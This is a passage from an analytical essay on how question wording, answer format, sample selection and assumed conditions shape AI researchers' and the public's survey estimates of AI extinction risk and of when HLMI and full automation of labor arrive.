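where s(A) is the support for A as described and s(B) the support for B. Listing the parts of an event usually brings more evidence to mind than naming the whole. If A consists of two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

In one experiment, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

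A question about extinction alone groups every other future into a single vague alternative, "it doesn't happen". The question with five outcomes splits that alternative into four named ones, and each gets some support of its own. Suppose extinction has a support of 1 and the vague alternative has 4. The judged probability of extinction is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. If the four named outcomes have supports of 3, 3, 2 and 1, their total is 9, and the probability falls to 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

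Support theory is also consistent with the odd result for loss of control. Its inequality only limits the support for a whole to the combined support for its parts, so a single part may have more support than the whole. But the theory doesn't predict which parts will, and the opposite result would have fitted it equally well.

### Partition dependence

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who study decision-making, found in 2005 that answers also depend on how many options a question offers, an effect they called partition dependence. They suggested that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the options, then adjust towards what they believe but stop too soon. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

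A simple formula shows the size of the problem. Suppose a respondent gives a weight of 10% to the even split and 90% to their own belief. With n options,

reported probability = 0.1 × (1/n) + 0.9 × belief.

Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 2% would report 3.8% (0.02 + 0.018) with five options. A question that asks only whether extinction will happen has two options, yes and no, so the same person would report 6.8% (0.05 + 0.018).

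Fitting the formula to the 2023 results gives an average belief of about 5.5% and a weight of 24% on the even split, which together reproduce both the 9% and the 16.2%. This isn't evidence that researchers reason this way, because with two unknowns and two results, some pair of values was almost bound to fit.

The individual answers fit partition dependence much less well. If everyone gave a weight of just 10% to an even split between two options, nobody would report less than 5%, but a quarter of respondents in 2024 gave 1% or less. If partition dependence affects these answers at all, it must affect some people far more than others. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists the 2016 medians for five outcomes, from best to worst, as 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These are a little more suggestive, because three of the five are at or near the 20% of an even split, but they may also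 be what researchers believed.

Partition dependence can't explain the gap between the general and loss-of-control wordings, because both have the same two options.

### Why ESPAI doesn't settle which theory is right

The one-outcome and five-outcome questions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Only the five-outcome question requires respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist and to give probabilities that add up to 100%. It also describes the worst outcome differently. Respondents saw the extinction question near the end of the survey, after thinking about other aspects of AI, which could have raised or lowered their answers.

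The two theories also don't predict the change between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, only 1.7 points below the mean for the general extinction wording. In 2023 the gap was 7.2 points, although neither question had changed, including the five options and their descriptions. Some of the change may be noise, as only 149 people answered the general wording in 2022.

A clean test would randomly assign researchers to two groups and give both the same assumptions about HLMI and the same description of the worst outcome. One group would give a probability for that outcome alone, and the other would divide 100% among all five outcomes.

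### What researchers mention unprompted

All of these questions mention extinction before the respondent does. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and about 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam took this as a sign that researchers are mostly not concerned about it.

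This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents could name only one worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but thinks widespread, convincing fakes are nearly certain might well name the fakes. ESPAI's respondents show the same pattern. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet about half of that survey's respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%.

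Very few researchers think of extinction first when asked an open question about the dangers of AI. Many of ESPAI's percentages may therefore be judgements made on the spot to answer the survey. We can't determine how many from one open question, since a researcher might have a settled estimate of 10% and never mention it.

### Who answered the survey

Wording matters little if the people who reply differ greatly from those who don't. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that they do, because many researchers aren't very worried about AI, and those researchers may have ignored the invitation and would have given lower estimates.

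Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Before the event, they answered a question adapted from ESPAI's general wording. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean and 34 points above it. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space and asked more than two years later, so the choice of people may not explain the whole difference. But no change of wording within ESPAI moved the mean by nearly as much.

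In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace responds to such doubts about the sample by noting that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also looked separately at respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

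Her figures are good evidence against bias from people quitting halfway, but weaker evidence against bias from the 85% who never replied. In the question with five outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median would be below 5%. Response rates can differ by that much between groups. Women, for example, responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, though they were too small a part of the sample to change the results much.

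Grace says O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is more vulnerable to this problem because it had a response rate of 4% and no reported attempt to measure the bias. Her best evidence is still the 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject. That result makes it less likely that the headline figure came from researchers who were already very worried about AI, but it also means that some of the researchers behind the figure had barely considered the question before answering.

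## What do respondents assume about the AI, the date and the conditions?

To answer a question about extinction from AI, people have to assume how capable the AI is, when it arrives and what governments do about it. ESPAI's extinction questions leave most of this to the respondent. The survey's forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything also differ by more than half a century depending on whether the question asks about every task or every occupation.

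### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 Grace and colleagues put the timing question to two separate random groups of researchers. The first group (1,714 people) gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The second (774 people) gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation. The table compares the two questions and gives the year in which each combined forecast reaches 50%. The dates for the December 2024 round come from Portfolio.

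| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do better and more cheaply than human workers | Every task | Every occupation |
| Do the machines have to exist? | Yes, they "can accomplish" every task | No, it is enough that they "could be built" |
| "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Included | Included |
| Assume that science continues without major disruption | Included | Not included |
| Questions about specific occupations first | No | Yes |
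| 50% date, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |
| 50% date, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% date, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% date, December 2024 survey | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) could also do every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). A consistent person should therefore date FAOL no later than HLMI. Researchers dated FAOL 69 years later than HLMI in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. The gap has exceeded 50 years in all four survey rounds, which rules out chance. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so it is unlikely that the two groups simply held different views.

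A respondent's estimate of the risk can depend on which machines they have in mind. Suppose someone believes that machines able to replace all human workers, if they exist by 2100, have a 10% chance of causing extinction by then. This person would put the risk at 8% if thinking about tasks led them to give such machines an 80% chance of existing by 2100, but at 4.5% if thinking about occupations led them to say 45%.

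Researchers' answers about extinction seem to fit the earlier dates better. In 2023, adding "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%, which at face value puts about eight-ninths of the risk within a century. People who thought full automation had only an even chance of arriving by 2116 might put more of the risk later. But this is weak evidence, because AI could cause a catastrophe long before it could do every job.

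### Why are the dates so far apart?

Testing the questions beforehand led Grace and colleagues to suspect that some respondents include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. "Every task" might suggest translating a text or writing code, while "every occupation" brings plumbers to mind. The FAOL group also named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 people) and in the sciences (77), followed by healthcare practitioners (56). This counts against the explanation, because building trades should have ranked near the top if respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle. However, AI researchers may just have thought first of jobs like their own.

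Respondents may also not take "every task" literally. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of reaching HLMI within 24 years, but of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. If HLMI must be able to do every task, it should not arrive before AI that can do one of the hardest. The answers could still be consistent, because machines might outperform human workers at every task without solving problems that those workers hadn't solved either.

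Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for an occupation they had named as one of the last to be automated. Someone who has just written that judges will take 90 years is unlikely to say that all occupations will take 40. The HLMI group had no such reminder. If this explains the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates, the FAOL dates may be more carefully considered, or thinking about the hardest cases may have made respondents too cautious.

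Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers who expect a world war or a collapse in funding would have to ignore it when forecasting HLMI but could count it when forecasting FAOL. The 2023 forecast for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so a straight line between them gives about 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is 10%. For disruption alone to explain that gap, researchers would have to be very pessimistic, seeing a two-in-three chance that some disaster blocks automation within 14 years.

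Finally, respondents may confuse what machines could do with what employers will use them for. Even specialists make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's instruction. A respondent who reads the question this way will add time for companies to reorganise and laws to change, and may expect some laws never to change.

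Opinions differ on how much time that adds. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It then gives even odds that less than ten years will pass before AI actually does half of them, including time to overcome regulation. A decade is far less than 69 years, but doing half of all knowledge work is a much lower bar than doing every job.

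We can't tell from the survey how much each explanation contributes, because the two sets of questions differ in several ways at once. Disruption is unlikely to be the full explanation, and the list of last occupations weakens the explanation based on physical work. The data don't let us separate the effect of thinking through specific jobs from the effect of confusing feasibility with adoption. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts was still unsure of the reason after the 2024 round. A better test would change one thing at a time, for example by asking some of the HLMI group about surgeons and truck drivers first.

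A third estimate from 2023 is much closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At a constant rate of progress, the median researcher's area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, so this estimate doesn't show that the HLMI date is right.

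### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI asks about timing in two formats, and each respondent gets only one throughout. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will be until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Questions about other milestones use 50 years instead of 40. This inconsistency began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

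Either way, each person provides three points, each consisting of a year and a probability. The analysts then fit a gamma curve to the points. This is a curve for the probability F(t) that the event has happened within t years:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

The number k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analysts choose the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. When k = 1, the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ).

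Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 20% chance within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 60% within 40. A curve with k = 1 and θ = 45 gives 20%, 36% and 59%, which is close to all three. The curve crosses 50% after about 31 years, so the analysis uses that as the researcher's 50% date, even though they never stated one.

The analysts combine the forecasts by averaging everyone's curves and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. Some people wrote "never" or "infinity", which the analysts replaced with 100 million years. These answers make the combined date later. If a tenth of respondents have curves that stay at zero, the others must average about 56% before the combined forecast reaches 50%.

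Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method assumes that HLMI will arrive. A researcher in the fixed-years group might give 20%, 30% and 40% because they think there is an even chance that HLMI will never arrive, but their curve will still rise past 50%. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes open-source code by Tom Adamczewski that lets anyone analyse the data in other ways.

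In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (about 2040), and the fixed-years group's after 34 (about 2057). This 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year fall in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which attracted much more attention. The fall was still real, since AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the later 2023 date was earlier than the combined date from 2022.

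Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. Doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive may account for some of the difference. A doubtful respondent can give low percentages in the fixed-years format, but in the fixed-probabilities format they have to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely or think of writing "never", and many may just name a year.

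Some respondents also misunderstood the task. Across the survey, 196 people gave probabilities that fell as the period grew longer, although anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Seven of them gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing a single total between the dates. The analysts removed these answers, but less obvious versions of the same mistake may remain.

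The effect of format may depend on the subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats. With more than 1,400 respondents, they would probably have detected a twofold difference like the one for HLMI.

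The answers for later dates still look different before any fitting:

| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years: chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Fixed years: chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Fixed probabilities: year it reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Fixed probabilities: year it reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Researchers who were asked how likely AI was to have subjective experience by 2100 said 70%, while those asked to name the year by which it would be 90% likely said 2100. The difference was wider among the public. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the fixed-probabilities format, which asked for years, may have produced dates that were too early because it didn't allow people to answer "never". When asked separately for the chance that AI would never have subjective experience, the public gave a median answer of 25%. Anyone who puts that chance above 10% can't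 consistently name a year for 90%, so at least half the public couldn't give an answer that matched their own estimate.

### Estimates that assume the AI arrives

A survey can also deal with "never" by asking about it first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the eighth wave of LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

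LEAP's panellists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming that this would happen, they then estimated when. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

The year by which experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving is later than 2050, though a reader who sees only "2050" may take that to be the year. If we treat the medians as one person's views, we can remove the assumption by multiplying each conditional probability by 80%.

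| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057. The condition alone therefore moves the date by roughly seven years. For someone who thought AGI only 55% likely this century but otherwise agreed with the experts, the 50% date would move close to 2100.

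LEAP's date is also later than ESPAI's 2042 date for HLMI, even though LEAP leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than people. The two dates aren't directly comparable. LEAP's AGI has to beat top professionals, be on sale and convince most of the panel, and the last two could take time. ESPAI's date assumes that science continues without major disruption, and it comes from different people who answered over a year earlier.

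Other conditions concern what AI can already do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, which presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. Much of their doubt about very fast progress apparently came from doubting that AI would get that good at research.

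Assumptions about safeguards can change what people conclude from a survey. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, assuming no new safeguards. With cost-effective safeguards, the number falls to five, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The five are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. We can't tell from either number how many risks the experts actually expect to exceed 10%, because that depends on which safeguards they think people will adopt.

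### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

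Their main question repeated ESPAI's general wording about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but added a condition in brackets: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

Of about 180 people who attended, Kestin and Soares could match the before and after surveys of 89. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards, and their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and six moved down. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

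People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't catching up with better-informed people. The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from two people, who had rated their own expertise, so it is weak evidence.

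Some of the rise may also come from a change in what people pictured. The question was about "future AI advances", so a newcomer might have thought of better chatbots before the talk and superhuman AI after it. They could then have given a higher answer without changing their mind about how dangerous either one is. Social pressure may also have raised the answers, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, because people had just spent an hour hearing about the danger. The survey can't separate these effects from real persuasion.

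The results also don't contradict ESPAI's median of 5%. The Harvard question rules out most government intervention and ESPAI's question doesn't, so the answers should have differed even if both surveys had asked the same people on the same day in the same format.

### Do forecasters already count on regulation?

The earlier sums for Marcus Williams's 70% combined the risk with and without regulation, and the same rule works for anyone's estimate. If "restricted" means that governments limit AI development, and the vertical bar means "given that", then

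P(doom) = P(doom | restricted) × P(restricted) + P(doom | unrestricted) × P(unrestricted).

Suppose a member of the Harvard audience answered 50%, which is their P(doom | unrestricted). If they also think restrictions are 50% likely and would reduce the risk to 10%, their overall estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. If an election then convinces them that restrictions are 75% likely, their overall estimate falls to 20%, although they have learned nothing new about AI.

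By the same formula, even if restrictions removed the risk entirely, this person would have to consider them 90% likely for their overall estimate to fall to 5%. Few people are that confident in governments, so the gap with ESPAI must have causes besides the added assumption, such as who attended.

ESPAI's extinction questions mention no policy, so respondents should allow for any regulation they expect. We don't know whether they do. One researcher might assume that governments will step in once the danger is obvious, and another might imagine companies carrying on as they do now. The second would in effect be answering the Harvard question. The two could agree on the risk with regulation, the risk without it and the chance of regulation, but still give very different answers because they read the question differently. In the survey results, this would look like a disagreement about AI.

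The HLMI question has a similar ambiguity. It tells respondents to assume no "major negative disruption" to science, but a treaty that halted AI research for 30 years might count as either a negative disruption or sensible policy. Respondents who rule out such a treaty because of the instruction will give earlier dates than those who don't. The forecasts of 2047 and 2042 may therefore be partly conditional on nobody stopping AI research, even though the question never mentions regulation.

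Asking for both conditional probabilities would remove much of this confusion, but it would not show what effect people think regulation has. Governments are more likely to restrict AI if it has already proved dangerous, so the futures with restrictions may also be those with the most dangerous AI. For example, AI might be hard to control in half of 1,000 equally likely futures and easy to control in the rest. Restrictions might halve the risk in both cases, from 40% to 20% when AI is hard to control and from 4% to 2% when it is easy, but governments would impose them much more often when it is hard.

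| | Restricted futures | Catastrophes | Unrestricted futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 400 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| AI is easy to control | 100 | 2 | 400 | 16 |
| Total | 500 | 82 | 500 | 56 |

Someone with these beliefs should give a P(doom | restricted) of 16.4% and a P(doom | unrestricted) of 11.2%. A reader could easily conclude that this person thinks restrictions increase the risk, when in fact the person believes they reduce it. A survey could find out what effect respondents expect restrictions to have by asking them to suppose that governments imposed the restrictions for a reason unrelated to how dangerous AI had turned out to be, such as an electricity shortage.

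## How far does the answer format move the number?

Two people can agree on the outcome, the deadline and the conditions and still give very different numbers because one was asked for a percentage and the other for odds. When a survey team asked members of the public about extinction in both formats, the typical estimate was more than half a million times lower when given as odds.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

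In 2022, alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams, who helped write up the results, says they were mostly from the UK and the US. Asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI by then. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalls in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he at first wondered whether the team had learned anything by asking the specialists.

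The team then went back to the same people and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
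|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the base-10 logarithm of the last column gives the size of each drop in orders of magnitude. For extinction from any cause, log₁₀(750,000) ≈ 5.9, which is why AI Impacts describes the drop as nearly six orders of magnitude, and for AI it is about 5.8. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

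A median can fall this far even if nearly half the respondents don't change their answers. Half of them had answered 5% or less the first time, so it would be enough for those people and a few others to switch to tiny numbers. The mean could still be much higher. If just one respondent in 100 had stuck with 5%, the mean would be at least 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 7,500 times the new median.

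The lower answers are not necessarily better either. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at about 1 in a million. Someone who accepts anything like that figure can hardly put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1 in 15 million.

### Was it the odds or the examples?

The team changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the results can't show which mattered more. Everyone also answered in percentages first, so some people may have taken the second request, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answers had been too high.

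Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about the cause. One expected that the examples of rare events had lowered the answers. Another blamed the odds format, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are mostly between 5% and 95%. The second reader added that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and "one in a thousand" like a high one, though they are equal. Someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" in odds may therefore keep adding zeros.

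One reader suggested giving some people percentages with rare examples (0.0003% for lightning) and others odds with common ones (1 in 6 for rolling a five, 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident). A full test would also need one group given percentages with common examples and another given odds with rare ones, and would assign people to the four groups at random.

| | Common examples | Rare examples |
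|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Group A | Group B |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Group C | Group D |

If group B's answers were far below group A's while group C's were close to A's, the examples would be responsible. If the reverse happened, the odds would be responsible. Both could also contribute. For instance, rare examples alone might divide the median by 1,000, and odds alone might divide it by 600. If the two effects multiplied, group D's median would be 600,000 times lower than group A's. Group D is needed to check whether they do.

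Some evidence suggests that the examples influenced the answers. Both medians in the second round were a little beyond 1 in 10 million, the chance of a newborn becoming president. In a further round, the team removed the rarest examples, and Karger says that several respondents chose the lowest number left on the list. He isn't sure why. They may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may only have meant that the risk was as low as anything on the list.

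The odds format can also be misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is the bigger risk, because 700 is the bigger number. A respondent who made this mistake would enter a huge X to express great alarm. The mistake probably wasn't common here, because extinction from AI got a larger X than extinction from all causes, as it should, since it is only part of that total.

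### Anchors, whole percentages and "50"

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the number was obviously irrelevant to the question.

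Lightning deaths are almost as unrelated to AI as the wheel's number was to Africa, but examples can also inform people. Karger demonstrated this with his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Her revised estimate was well above the lightning figure, so she did more than copy it. Deaths from stings can be counted, but nobody can check whether such examples also bring people's estimates of extinction risk closer to the truth.

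Small numbers may also lower estimates through the unlikelihood effect, in which people judge an outcome less likely after seeing the small probability of each route to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) found that earlier evidence for this effect came largely from a few people who gave extremely low answers. A few people can't explain the public survey result, because at least half the respondents must have given tiny numbers for the median to fall as it did.

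A percentage scale has anchors too, because it runs from 0 to 100 and encourages whole numbers. Respondents can type decimals if the form allows, but 0.00001% is awkward to write and hard to picture. With odds, they can make the chance ten times smaller by typing one more zero.

Answers of 50, in the middle of the scale, can be misleading. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer 50 mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea, rather than that an event is as likely as not. If one respondent in 20 answers a question about extinction this way, those people alone contribute 2.5 points to the mean, whatever everyone else believes, but barely affect the median. Irving's 50% was similarly the middle of a very wide range, but he explained it, and most survey forms leave no room for that.

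Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and two colleagues found in 2000 that people answered 50% less often when asked what share of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about one person's risk. That format is hard to apply to extinction, because there is only one humanity. Another option is a visual scale. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that having people mark a point on one reduced answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who are less comfortable with numbers.

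Marking a probability on a line is nearly useless for tiny risks. On a 10-centimetre line, 1% is a millimetre from the end and 1 in a million is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from it. A line can also distort answers about ordinary probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer specialists who had to mark several probabilities on a single line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They complained that the line gave them very little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks partly for appearance.

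### Would experts and superforecasters change their answers as much?

A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, told readers of the announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters should be more fluent in probability than the public.

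The superforecasters' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 included 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. A reluctance to type decimals therefore can't explain why they gave AI 0.38%.

Their fluency may not extend to probabilities as small as one in a million, though. Forecasting tournaments usually score a yes-or-no question by the Brier rule, 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened and 0 is a perfect score. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 1% scores 0.0002, and someone who gave it 1 in a million scores almost exactly 0. The difference is tiny on a scale that runs to 2, so a forecaster can build an excellent record without learning to tell the two probabilities apart. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned before the tournament that estimates of tiny probabilities are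 unstable, and proposed giving forecasters practice with chances below 1%.

A critic in the same discussion accepted that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but replied that a drop smaller than the public's six orders of magnitude could still be very large. If the new format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. Both groups would have moved far less than the public, yet hardly anyone would cite such figures as a reason to worry. The experts' estimate, which had been eight times the superforecasters', would also end up slightly below it.

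Critics point to possible anchors in the tournament itself. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. If the list anchored the experts, the effect was weak, because their median fell from 6% at the start to 3% at the end. The superforecasters had the same list and stayed below 1%.

Only an experiment could settle this, and in September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried the examples on either group. He also said Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger study of how to ask about low probabilities. A few hundred people had taken part by then, and some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't know whether the difference would hold up. Atanasov's full results don't seem to have appeared since, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the public survey.

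### Does a researcher's "5%" mean a tiny chance?

The same doubt applies to AI Impacts' surveys, where researchers also answer in percentages. In the organization's FAQ, Katja Grace gives four reasons to think that most researchers who write 5% don't mean something like one in a million.

She first considers rounding. Someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. She would not be surprised if many of the 0s and 1s stood for tiny fractions, but the effect on the mean is small. About a quarter of respondents in the 2024 round answered 1% or less, and replacing all their answers with zero would lower the mean of 18.2% by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

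This rules out rounding, but people can get to 5% in other ways. Some may use it to mean "small". Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and would lean towards a lower risk of extinction, which she put at 15%. The public respondents who later wrote 1 in 30 million had, at the median, first written 2%, which rounding would not produce either.

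Grace also argues from the rest of the distribution. If 5% really means less than 1%, she asks, what do 10% and 50% mean? Many researchers gave answers that high, and it would be strange if lots of them truly believed the risk was above 10% but almost none believed it was near 5%. I find this the most convincing of the four reasons, and the 2024 results have strengthened it. In that round 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median would still be 10% even if everyone who answered less had meant one in a million. It would fall only if some of those who answered 10% or more really meant a lower number. We can't rule that out from the public survey, because we can't tell from its medians whether people whose first answers were high also lowered them.

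She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. The comparison with asteroids supports her point about reliability. The lack of a replication is a weaker argument, because anchoring is well established and only the size of this drop is surprising. No one appears to have tried and failed to replicate the effect with AI researchers.

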